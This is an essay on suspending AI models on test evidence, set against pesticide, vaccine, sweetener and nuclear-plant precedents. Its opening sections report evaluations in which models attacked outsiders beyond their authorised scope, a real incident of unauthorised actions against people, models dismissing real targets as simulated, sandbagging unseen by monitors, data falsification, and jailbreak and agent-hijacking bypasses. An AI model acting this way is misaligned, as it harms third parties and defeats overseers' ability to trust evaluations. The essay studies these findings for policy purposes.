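*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for one such tendency, run on AISI's behalf. The researchers gave models difficult hacking exercises, with notes describing earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The instructions named the networks that the model could attack, but internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The researchers watched whether the model would try to reach its target indirectly by attacking outsiders, such as open-source maintainers. Other AI models simulated every computer that the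 tested model contacted. The researchers also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity.

GPT-6 Astra tried to plant harmful code with an outsider in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release but published its report on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began selling it.

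Souly and colleagues ran each of the 90 scenarios in their main comparison five times, which makes about 450 runs each for Astra and Sol. They tested GPT-5.5 on only some of the scenarios. If the Astra and Sol runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 25% to 34% for Astra and 4% to 9% for Sol. The runs are not quite independent, because those of the same scenario share its peculiarities. In the extreme case where all five runs of a scenario always end the same way, each model effectively has only 90 runs, and the intervals widen to about 21% to 39% and 3% to 13%. These still don't overlap, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

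It is much less clear how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the 29% comes from scenarios that AISI had a model write, with guidance on what was likely to draw out the behaviour. The rate also varies between versions of the test and between models. An earlier version, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), produced the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a later run on eight models, with rates of 32% for Astra, 7% for Sol and 60% for Mythos 5. Small changes in the instructions also affect the results. On the ten scenarios that had drawn out the behaviour most in Astra, Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

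OpenAI ran a different test, which ranked the same two models in the opposite order. It replayed 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks up to the last step and let each model finish. An automated monitor then flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra got 34 flags and Sol got 73. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but both rankings could well be right, because AISI gave the models a nearly impossible task while OpenAI sampled routine work. Someone deciding whether to suspend Astra would need to know how often customers give it nearly impossible tasks.

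Missing classifiers create a gap of another kind. Evaluators switch them off to measure the underlying model, as OpenAI explains, and Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of what they saw. The 29% therefore describes the model and not the product. The number of attempts that get through in ordinary use is roughly

*N × s × p × m*

where *N* is the number of sessions, *s* the share of sessions that resemble the test, *p* the tendency to attack in such sessions, and *m* the share of attacks that the safeguards miss. AISI measured only *p*. Suppose, with invented values for the rest, that a product has a million sessions. If one in 10,000 resembles the test and the safeguards miss 1% of attacks, fewer than one attempt gets through. If one in 100 resembles it and the safeguards miss 10%, the answer is 290. The developer is the only party with the logs to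 estimate *s*, and it can measure *m* by running the same test with the classifiers on.

### Noticing the test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that Astra's correctly described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it detects that they are simulated, the 29% figure overstates the danger, and the difference between Astra and Sol may partly reflect how easily each detects a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of half of their study for this reason.

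But a model that calls its surroundings fake may be mistaken or may be making an excuse. Souly and colleagues found that Astra declared a code synthetic because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's exercises had access to the live internet and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5, which Commerce had cleared for return weeks earlier after an unrelated dispute about safeguards. Mythos 5 had reasoned that a real person it was targeting was a character in the exercise.

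Järviniemi and colleagues investigated that reasoning by replaying the case in a simulation. They stopped the record just before the attack and edited the model's notes, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 now usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample. Even after they added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. This supports the concern of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young that a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to what an agent does. It also suggests that the model concluded "this is only a simulation" because that allowed the task to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence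 even when the model has said that the setting is simulated. That seems right as long as the behaviour is taken as evidence that the tendency exists, not of how often it occurs.

Suspicion of being tested can also lower the measured rate of misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave well for that reason alone. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models considered this much more often and attacked far less, at 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and never for Opus 5.5. AISI cannot tell whether Anthropic improved the models or they just got better at spotting the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about its character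 either way. After a suspension, a developer that retrains a model and gets a clean retest may have removed the tendency, or may have taught the model to recognise the test.

These counts of awareness are minimums, because researchers can count only what a model writes down. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessors had. When OpenAI gave models arbitrary instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length and Sol in 16.1%. When told to, Astra can also underperform on purpose without monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported it doing this unprompted, but written reasoning is now a less reliable way for evaluators to validate their tests than it was a year ago.

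### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a laboratory runs a model 300 times and sees no misbehavior. If the model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 events in a million sessions. The "rule of three" approximates this 95% upper limit as 3/*n* after *n* clean runs.

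More runs lower the ceiling on the event rate slowly. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that bad data would do, it falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. Even after a test that unusually large, the same arithmetic shows that the true rate could still be as high as 150 in a million. A laboratory would need three million clean runs to lower the ceiling to one in a million. Long agent tasks are expensive, and at the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, three million runs would cost about $500 million.

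This assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the laboratory got its 300 runs by repeating 60 scenarios five times, they could provide as little evidence as 60 independent runs, which would put the ceiling near 5%. If the model recognised the test, the calculation doesn't apply to real use.

Even hundreds of clean runs cannot rule out a behaviour that one well-documented bad run can establish. An afternoon of testing can therefore give a government or developer enough evidence to worry about a released model, but showing that the worry was mistaken takes far more work.

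### What a bypass opens up

A safeguard bypass found in testing leads to harm only if it works on dangerous requests as well as trivial ones, people who would abuse it learn of it before the developer blocks it, and it gives them something they couldn't get elsewhere.

A developer can often train a filter against a narrow bypass, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in under three weeks. A universal bypass is much more dangerous, because someone with no jailbreaking skill can copy it from a forum and use it for any request in the class it unlocks. To tell which kind they have found, evaluators must try the bypass on many varied requests, including the hardest ones the model can fulfil.

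Even a universal jailbreak is a poor reason by itself to suspend a model. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A government that suspended every model for which someone could find a universal jailbreak would have to suspend the most carefully protected models along with the worst. The decision also has to depend on what the model can do once its safeguards are bypassed.

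Evaluators may also have broken only one of a product's layers of protection. OpenAI notes that its own jailbreak tests measure only one layer, because they attack the main model without the classifiers that surround it in the product. But flaws that look harmless separately can be serious together, so a regulator who relies on a first assessment can miss a serious attack. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a released OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two security flaws that it at first thought useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), CAISI's team then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent and got an attack that worked about half the time. In some circumstances it could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the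 user on websites where they had logged in.

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. One of OpenAI's tests accounts for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. The 63% figure slightly overstates the risk for a hosted model, because the developer can notice a customer who has failed 50 times and close the account.

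Whatever a bypass lets through must then be compared with what other tools provide. A fair comparison gives the same requests, number of attempts and supporting software to the model with the bypass, to other public models, and to someone with only a search engine. Hong and colleagues included an internet group of this last kind, without which their 5.2% could not be interpreted. The choice of comparison can change the verdict. On hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, failed every Zero Energy run. In December 2026, a bypass that released Astra's full ability would therefore have given an attacker much more than Sol could, while one that released only Sol's level of ability would have added almost nothing.

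The significance of a test finding also changes as other models catch up. In mid-2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an ability that only one hosted model has in June will be in models anyone can download by about the end of the year. Suspending the hosted model would give defenders until then to repair their systems.

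## When have regulators acted on animal or laboratory data alone?

For decades, the agencies that regulate vaccines, food and pesticides have had to respond when a rat study or a new laboratory method reveals something alarming about a product already in wide use, but officials cannot identify anyone it has hurt. In the United States, regulators have paused a vaccine and lifted the pause within about two months, suspended several pesticides, and tried to ban a sweetener, though Congress blocked the ban before it took effect.

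### Pig-virus DNA in a vaccine

GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix is an oral vaccine that protects infants against rotavirus, which causes severe stomach illness. In early 2010 a team of American academics tested it with a new technology for detecting viral genetic material and found DNA from porcine circovirus type 1 (PCV1), a pig virus. On 22 March the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that doctors temporarily stop using Rotarix.

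Nobody had evidence of harm from PCV1, the virus found in the Rotarix vaccine. CDC's *Recommendation to Temporarily Suspend Usage of GlaxoSmithKline Rotarix (Rotavirus) Vaccine* (2010), a notice from the US public health agency, told doctors that PCV1 was not known to cause disease in people or animals, which is why vaccine makers did not routinely look for it. It also said that vaccinated patients appeared to be at no greater risk. Follow-up tests by the company and FDA showed that the virus had been in the product since early development, according to BioCentury's *Rotarix regulatory update* (2010). The infants in the clinical trials had therefore received the contaminated vaccine, so any common, fast-acting effect would already have shown up, though a rare or slow one might not have.

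FDA described its pause on Rotarix as a precaution while it learned more. The Hong Kong Consumer Council (2010) noted that American doctors could switch to Merck's RotaTeq, in which nobody had detected porcine circovirus 1 at that point. Hong Kong's health department went further than FDA and ordered Rotarix off shelves and out of hospitals and surgeries. The World Health Organization looked at the same finding and kept Rotarix on its list of prequalified vaccines (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *FDA, WHO, Global Advisory Committee Statements on porcine circovirus 1*, 2010). These decisions may have differed partly because the vaccine's benefits vary by country. FDA wrote in *Rotarix Vaccine* (2010) that rotavirus vaccines prevent hospital stays in the United States and deaths in other parts of the world, so a pause would lead to more deaths elsewhere.

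In May FDA told doctors to use Rotarix again after reviewing laboratory results and the scientific literature and consulting experts, according to I.M. Matters' *Rotarix OK for use again* (2010), a notice for physicians. FDA called the risk theoretical. It also referred to pig-virus findings in "rotavirus vaccines", in the plural, so the substitute vaccine seems to have had a similar problem. The pause was a false alarm in this report's terms, though it probably did little harm to American families, who had another vaccine to turn to.

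### Hormones in fetal rats

DCPA, sold as Dacthal, was a weedkiller used on broccoli, cabbage and onions. By 1999, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which licenses pesticides in the United States, had seen signs of thyroid effects in rats. In 2013 it ordered AMVAC, the sole manufacturer, to submit more than 20 studies by January 2016 (EPA, 2024). One was a comparative thyroid assay, which measures the chemical's effect on thyroid hormones in pregnant rats and their young. AMVAC submitted it in August 2022, four months after EPA had moved to suspend the product for missing data.

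EPA published the results and its reasoning in the Federal Register (2024). Fetal rats had lower levels of two thyroid hormones when their mothers received 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day. The fetuses were unaffected at 0.1 milligrams, and the mothers' thyroids showed no ill effect even at 10. EPA estimated that people who mixed or sprayed the product could absorb up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. A pregnant worker could therefore absorb more than twice the dose that altered hormones in fetal rats without having any symptoms herself.

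EPA starts from the highest dose that did no harm in rats, which for DCPA was 0.1 milligrams. It divides by ten because humans may be more sensitive than rats, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. That gives 0.001 milligrams, and EPA treats any higher exposure as a concern. EPA assessed 39 ways of handling DCPA, and in 37 of them workers would exceed this level even with the best protective clothing or closed equipment. The label let workers back into a sprayed field after 12 hours, but for most tasks their exposure would stay above the level for more than 30 days. Spray drift was a concern more than 300 feet from the edge of the field.

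EPA cited no injured child and relied on separate medical research that links disturbed thyroid hormones in the womb to low birth weight, lower IQ and impaired motor skills. It explained that these effects may not be obvious at birth, and that people are unlikely to connect them with a pesticide when they do appear. One of the best reasons for acting on animal data is that waiting for victims does not bring better evidence if doctors cannot trace the injuries to the product.

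To avoid a shutdown, AMVAC had cancelled most of its DCPA products, stopped selling the rest, and proposed buffer zones and limits on how much each worker could handle. EPA replied that these measures would not reduce exposure enough, that it could not enforce a voluntary halt, and that growers still had stocks of the weedkiller. By contrast, a developer that hosts its own model can switch off every copy. EPA expected growers of bok choy, kale and similar crops to lose up to 20% of gross revenue, with almost no noticeable effect on consumers.

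On 6 August 2024, EPA suspended all products containing the pesticide DCPA, its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. The pesticide statute lets EPA do this before holding a hearing, but the manufacturer can then demand an expedited hearing or go straight to court, and the order lapses after 90 days unless EPA starts proceedings to cancel the product. The manufacturer, AMVAC, chose to give up its remaining products, and EPA made the cancellation final on 22 October.

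Because AMVAC gave in, EPA's reasoning was never tested in a contested case. The legal test for an emergency is whether serious harm is substantially likely during the three or four months that a hearing would take. EPA's two-year delay after receiving the study does not rule out an emergency under that test, because the delay did nothing to make pregnant workers safer.

### Five strains of mice

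In the early 1970s EPA took much longer over aldrin and dieldrin, two related insecticides whose only US maker was Shell Chemical. Farmers used almost 12 million pounds of aldrin in 1972, mainly against insects that attack corn. Aldrin quickly turns into dieldrin in the soil, where it lasts for years. Crops absorb the dieldrin, livestock eat the crops, and people consume the residues in milk, meat and poultry.

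The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked EPA in December 1970 to suspend both chemicals. According to the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A.* (1975), EPA started cancellation proceedings in March 1971 but twice declined to stop sales while they ran. In August 1974, a year into the hearings, EPA's Administrator, Russell Train, announced that new evidence showed an "imminent hazard". An administrative law judge heard the case for four weeks and recommended suspension, which Train ordered on 1 October.

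Train relied on cancers in five strains of mice. As support, he cited three rat studies that he thought showed a "strong probability" of cancer in rats too. The judge had found the rat data insufficient, in a finding reproduced in the legal journal Environmental Law Reporter (1974). Neither man relied on human cancer cases, but they did have studies that had found dieldrin in most of the food Americans ate. Environmental Law Reporter's *Shell Battles to Save Dieldrin and to Weaken Federal Controls* (1974) reports that scientists thought breast-fed babies were in the most danger.

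Shell's own evidence hurt its case. The company had found a significant number of malignant liver tumours in mice from strains unusually resistant to them. One of its scientific witnesses estimated the chance that a chemical with these effects in mice would cause cancer in people at "only 70 percent" (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). He meant this as reassurance, but the judge and Train considered 70 percent more than enough.

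The suspension still let people inject the chemicals deep into the ground, where the residues would stay in place, to control termites, and dip the roots of non-food plants in them. Train also let dealers and farmers use up stocks that Shell had made before August because he assumed little was left. Those stocks were later estimated at about 5% of the 1974 supply of aldrin granules, and the appeals court sent that exemption back for reconsideration.

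Critics at the time mainly faulted EPA for being slow. Environmental Law Reporter's *1974 Developments Underscore Need for Altered Standard of Proof* (1975) blamed the delay on EPA's belief that it could not prove an imminent hazard, and called the possible damage from three more years of use "incalculable". Both that damage and the benefit of the suspension would be very hard to measure, because when most of a country's food contains a chemical, there are few unexposed people whose cancer rates can be compared with everyone else's.

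Train acted again on similar grounds in July 1975, when he halted most production of two more insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane, citing "an imminent human cancer hazard". This time the administrative law judge had recommended against suspension, and Train overruled him, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Imminent Hazards from Pesticides* (1976) describes. The appeals court upheld this suspension too.

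### Eight hundred cans of soda

In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after Canadian studies found cancer in rats that ate it. The rats' diet was 5% saccharin, which American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine* likens to 800 cans of soda a day. Canada announced a ban the same day. FDA officials said the law gave them no choice. Under the Delaney clause of the food safety statute, no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in humans or animals, regardless of the dose or what people would lose from a ban.

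Banning saccharin would have removed the only non-nutritive sweetener left on the American market, because FDA had banned cyclamate, another artificial sweetener, in 1969, also based on animal studies. In April 1977 FDA offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared foods. That did not satisfy Congress, which passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) in November. The act barred the government for 18 months from restricting saccharin based on the existing evidence, and required further studies and warning labels.

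FDA's proposed saccharin ban never took effect. The agency formally withdrew the proposal in 1991 because of newer studies, and Congress repealed the warning requirements in 1996 and 2000. Food Engineering's *Congress Clears Saccharin* reports that the federal National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of carcinogens. EPA eventually agreed that saccharin was not hazardous, according to *Saccharin Saga* in Reason, a magazine generally hostile to such bans.

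The cancers in rats were reproducible. Reason's *Sweet Truth* (1984) notes that by then four independent tests had found them and no suitably designed test had failed to. But repeating the result did not tell scientists what a can or two a day would do to a person. Similarly, a repeatable rate of bad behaviour in an AI test does not tell regulators what the model would do to people in ordinary use.

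### What courts have accepted

Shell challenged the aldrin suspension by arguing that nobody could reliably infer human cancer from mice. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument and nearly all of Shell's others. The statute allowed a suspension to prevent an "imminent hazard". The judges held that this meant serious harm had to be substantially likely during the year or two that the cancellation hearings would take, and that no crisis was required. They also accepted that Train could act while respectable scientists disagreed with him, as long as some of them supported him.

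Two features of pesticide law made the judges lenient toward EPA. The manufacturer always has to show that its product is safe, so EPA did not have to prove it unsafe. A suspension is also temporary, and the court described it as a preliminary assessment of probabilities, with a fuller hearing to settle the hard questions. An agency can reasonably act on thinner evidence when a proper examination of it will soon follow. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models had an immediate effect like a suspension's, but no such hearing was to follow.

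Shell also argued that farmers would switch to heptachlor, which posed an identical cancer risk. Anthropic has similarly argued that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The court answered that no law requires an agency to address every hazard at once. It also cited evidence that there was too little heptachlor to replace aldrin, so total use of harmful pesticides would fall. That second answer would not help a government that suspends one hosted model, because the model's customers can switch to a rival the same day.

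In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the same court considered how certain EPA had to be before it made refiners reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. A panel of judges struck the rules down in January 1975, but the full court reinstated them in a close vote. The D.C. Circuit majority read the phrase as allowing EPA to act on a significant risk, and wrote that regulation under such a statute "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". EPA had ordered annual reductions rather than an immediate stop, which gave refiners time to adjust. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) stresses how deeply the judges disagreed about acting on predictions.

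The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost a similar case in 1983. In 1982 it had banned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation pumped into house walls, because the foam gives off formaldehyde gas. People had already reported harm before the ban. The Commission had investigated 350 homes whose occupants complained of symptoms such as sore eyes, coughing and nausea, and some had gone to hospital. But its claim that the foam caused cancer rested on one rat study by an industry-funded institute. In preliminary results after 18 months, 20% of the rats had nasal cancer, according to the Commission's *Formaldehyde Study From National Academy Of Sciences*.

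The rats had breathed formaldehyde at far higher levels than people do at home. The Commission used a computer model to estimate the risk at household levels from the rat results and measurements in 1,164 insulated homes. The estimated extra cancer risk for someone who lived in such a home for nine years was between 0 and 51 in a million.

In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the Commission's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. The judges objected that many of the 1,164 homes in which formaldehyde had been measured were chosen because of complaints, so they could not represent the average home. The Commission also had measurements from test panels kept in conditions like those of an unheated house. The two sets of measurements were similar, but the court held that this "validate[s]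 neither". The industry produced eleven studies covering about 10,000 workers exposed to formaldehyde, none of which found a significant excess of cancer. The Commission replied that the studies were small and had not accounted for how much gas the workers breathed, and the court thought the truth lay somewhere between the two positions.

The Commission had conceded that the ban needed both its findings, on irritation and on cancer, so the ban could not stand once the cancer finding failed. The Commission asked for a rehearing, alleging "significant factual and legal errors" by the court.

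The judges agreed that the foam appreciably raised formaldehyde levels in homes, but they rejected a seemingly precise risk estimate because the data could not support it. An official who multiplied GPT-6 Astra's attack rate in AISI's scenarios by the number of customer sessions would make the same mistake. A competent lawyer would point out that the scenarios were not a random sample of Astra's work, just as the complaint homes were not a random sample of American housing.

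The Council of the EU banned farmers from adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to feed to make animals grow faster. It did so because bacteria that became resistant in animals might make related antibiotics useless in people. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued in a European court and lost on every claim (UNEP 2002). In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court ruled that the Council did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk resting on unverified conjecture (quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case).

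The severity of the danger mattered a good deal. In 1999 a judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. According to the European Court of Justice press release on that decision, he could not rule out the spread of resistance to human medicine, which might leave doctors unable to treat some infections effectively. A government worried about engineered pathogens would make the same kind of argument about an AI model. Under the Pfizer rule, it would also need some scientific work showing that the model helps people make such pathogens, not just general worry about powerful AI.

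### Why some orders survived

The number of studies seems to have mattered less than how closely the test conditions matched the conditions in which people were exposed to the product. Train won with many mouse studies, and the Commission lost with one rat study. But the DCPA order also relied mostly on a single study, which nobody has discredited, and the proposed saccharin ban collapsed even though four studies agreed.

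EPA's highest estimates of how much DCPA workers absorbed were above the dose that had affected fetal rats, so the agency did not need a model to predict effects at much lower doses. Small amounts of dieldrin in feed had produced tumours, and people were eating dieldrin. The formaldehyde and saccharin cases required a long extrapolation from high doses to low ones, which critics attacked. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and the political pressure over saccharin, which diabetics and dieters wanted to keep, would have been strong at any dose.

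The upheld orders also concerned grave harms that are hard to undo, such as cancer or infections that stop responding to treatment, and the judges were willing to let officials act on these before the science was settled. The law also mattered, because Congress had told EPA to act on hazards and significant risks but required the Commission to find an unreasonable risk before issuing any safety rule. Shell might have won if aldrin had been a consumer product under the Commission's statute.

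Officials also had to give reasons that the manufacturer could challenge. Shell had a four-week hearing before its suspension took effect, and AMVAC could have had a hearing soon after its own did. In an earlier pesticide case brought by Dow Chemical, a federal court listed five factors EPA must consider: how serious the threatened harm is, how soon it would come, how probable it is, what the public gains from the product, and how good the information is. EPA addressed each factor for DCPA. Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic a much fuller explanation under the pesticide statute.

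The damaging evidence often came from the manufacturer or its industry. Shell ran mouse studies, AMVAC ran the thyroid assay under orders from EPA, and the chemical industry's institute found cancers in rats exposed to formaldehyde. A company finds it hard to dismiss its own laboratory as biased or incompetent, which is a practical argument for making AI developers run and disclose particular tests after release.

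### Rats and models

A toxicologist can say how much of a chemical the animal received, how much a person receives, and how the effect changes between the two. AI tests have no agreed unit of dose. The closest equivalents are how much computing an evaluator lets an agent use, how many attempts it gets, and how hard the scenario pushes it towards bad behaviour. Increasing any of these can draw out more of what evaluators are looking for, much as a higher dose can strengthen a chemical's effect. But nobody knows how to convert the pressure in a test scenario into the pressure in ordinary use. Even a small change can have a large effect, as when one added sentence about scope stopped most of Astra's attacks.

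EPA's two divisions by ten are also imprecise. The first allows for EPA's admittedly limited understanding of how developing thyroids differ between rats and humans. AI regulators could adopt a similar safety factor, but at present they would have to choose its size without any record of how test results have compared with real events.

Validation means having such a record, and toxicology had some of it by 1974. The judge in the aldrin case found that, with one possible exception, every chemical that causes cancer in people also causes it in animals. This means that animal tests rarely miss a human carcinogen, but it does not show whether a chemical that causes cancer in mice also causes it in people, which is what the regulator needs to know.

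The chance that a chemical flagged by rodent tests causes cancer in people depends on how many harmless chemicals the tests also flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 chemicals cause cancer in people and the tests catch 95 of them. If the tests also flag 45 of the 900 harmless ones, then 95 of the 140 flagged chemicals, or 68%, are dangerous, which is close to the estimate by Shell's witness. If they flag 180 harmless ones, the share drops to 35%. Rodent tests wrongly flagged saccharin. A later section covers how often early warnings of all kinds prove false.

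Nobody yet knows how many models that fail a test like AISI's supply-chain exercise would attack outsiders in real use, or how many that pass would. The Boston laboratory trial was a step towards validation, because it checked whether models with high scores on biology questions helped beginners do laboratory work. It was too small to answer even that question.

AI tests have one large advantage over animal tests: they examine the product itself. Differences between rats and people can make a rat study irrelevant, but an evaluator who tests Astra is testing the same weights that customers use, usually with some safeguards switched off. Uncertainty remains because the evaluator simulates the model's surroundings, including the company network and the open-source maintainer. With DCPA, EPA was sure of the exposure and had to infer the effect on people. An AI evaluator sees the behaviour directly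 and has to infer how often real users will meet it and whether it will work on real targets.

Rotarix is therefore a closer precedent for a jailbreak than any of the rat studies. Outsiders applied a new method to the actual product and found something the manufacturer had missed. Nobody disputed that the pig DNA was there, just as nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. In both cases the question was whether the finding mattered. FDA paused use of the vaccine first, with a substitute available and no evidence of harm, and answered the question in about two months.

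AI models can now recognise when they are being tested, a problem that animal toxicity studies do not have. A rat does not know that it is in a study, and its liver would respond the same way if it did. Astra usually recognised AISI's simulations, and evaluators cannot be sure which way this biases the results.

Models are also much easier than pesticides to retest and repair. AMVAC took nine years to deliver one thyroid study of DCPA, while AISI could reword its scenarios, rerun them, and compare several models on the same test. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks, but a chemical like DCPA cannot be repaired this way. Quick repair makes a temporary suspension more sensible for AI than for pesticides, because the product has a real prospect of returning safer.

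Acting on one unrepeated result is harder to excuse when the test can be repeated quickly. When Train suspended aldrin, another set of lifetime studies in mice would have meant years of further exposure. The US government, by contrast, could have asked CAISI to try Amazon's technique on harder targets over a weekend, or asked Anthropic to restrict the model during the test. If officials thought even a weekend's delay was too dangerous, they could still have suspended Fable 5 first and run the test within days.

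## When have machines and software been stopped on tests or analysis alone?

In March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ordered five of them to shut down because of a mistake in a computer program. Engineers had used the program years earlier to calculate whether the reactors' pipes would survive an earthquake, and it had added up the forces incorrectly. No earthquake had struck and no pipe had broken when the NRC gave the order.

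### Plus four and minus three

An earthquake moves the ground both sideways and up and down, and each motion puts a load on a pipe. The engineering firm Stone and Webster's program calculated the two loads separately and added them with their signs, so loads in opposite directions partly cancelled, and 4 and −3 came out as 1. That is right only if engineers know how the two motions line up in time, which the program did not consider. Denton (1979), who signed the NRC's shutdown orders, wrote that engineers should ignore the signs, which would give 7, or use a method such as the square root of the sum of the squares, which would give 5.

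The error surfaced in 1978, when Stone and Webster reanalysed pipes at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania for an unrelated modification and a newer program predicted much higher stresses than the old one. In December the plant's owner told NRC that the two programs combined forces differently, but did not elaborate, according to a notice that NRC (1979) sent to a congressman. An NRC inspector kept asking about the discrepancy, and NRC learned the cause at a meeting on 8 March 1979. On 13 March it gave the operators 48 hours to reach cold shutdown. Beaver Valley's owner had already stopped its reactor, and one of the two reactors at Surry, in Virginia, was down for repairs.

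NRC feared that one earthquake could break a pipe carrying cooling water and also disable the emergency systems meant to cope with the break. Two weeks after the order, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, and Senator Gary Hart asked why NRC had closed five plants over a calculation while some reactors of the same make as the damaged one kept running. In NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*, officials said that the earthquake risk had seemed at least as high as the risk of a repeat of Three Mile Island, because a repeat needed several actions in a particular order, whereas one earthquake could defeat a plant's main protection and its backup together.

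They did not expect an earthquake soon. Denton had estimated that the chance of one stronger than the plants were designed for was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each site. The NRC later warned that such estimates can vary more than tenfold depending on the assumptions, and on one measure its revised estimates for the Maine Yankee plant ranged from once in 700 years to once in 50 years.

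Witnesses for Stone and Webster suggested milder measures to Congress: running at lower power, keeping an earthquake watch, and adding staff. The NRC (1979) considered whether each would make the pipes safer. Lower power would leave the pipes just as hot and under the same pressure, nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately, and extra staff would not strengthen the pipes.

The orders also required the operators, before reopening, to reanalyse the pipes with a program free of the error and fix whatever fell short of the engineering code. The NRC checked the new programs by having operators use them to solve test problems that Brookhaven National Laboratory had solved independently.

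Maine Yankee restarted first, on 24 May. According to the NRC's *Termination of Order to Show Cause* (1979), its owner had only needed to weld stiffeners to two pipe supports. Replacement power had cost about $450,000 a day, or roughly $32 million over the ten weeks. The others restarted in August, except the Surry reactor that was under repair. By then, the reanalysis at Beaver Valley had shown that the plant needed six supports modified, three shock absorbers added and at least one pipe connection reinforced. About 5% of the stresses and loads calculated there would have exceeded their limits in an earthquake much weaker than the one the plant was supposed to withstand.

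The same order, issued over the same error, looks like a false alarm at Maine Yankee but a sound decision at Beaver Valley. NRC at first thought that Maine Yankee's designers had used the faulty method extensively, but they had used it on only 19 pipe lines. About two dozen plants had used some form of it, and several that had used it on only a few systems stayed open while their owners redid the calculations. Maine Yankee would probably have stayed open too if NRC had known on 13 March how little the method had been used there. Quickly checking where the method had been used might have saved most of the $32 million, but the plant would have kept running during the check.

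Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, complains that the shutdowns added 180,000 barrels a day to American oil demand during the Iranian oil crisis. NRC's own estimates total 75,000 barrels a day for the three plants whose output had to be replaced with oil, which was still a heavy cost. *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that NRC had no guidelines for deciding when to close a plant, and had closed some while letting others with similar problems keep running.

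### An order left in the drawer

In 2001 the NRC had weaker evidence, drawn from other reactors, where inspectors had found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, says every other American plant like Davis-Besse, in Ohio, had these cracks. NRC staff drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December for an inspection. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to wait for its scheduled refuelling at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order, and the plant ran until 16 February.

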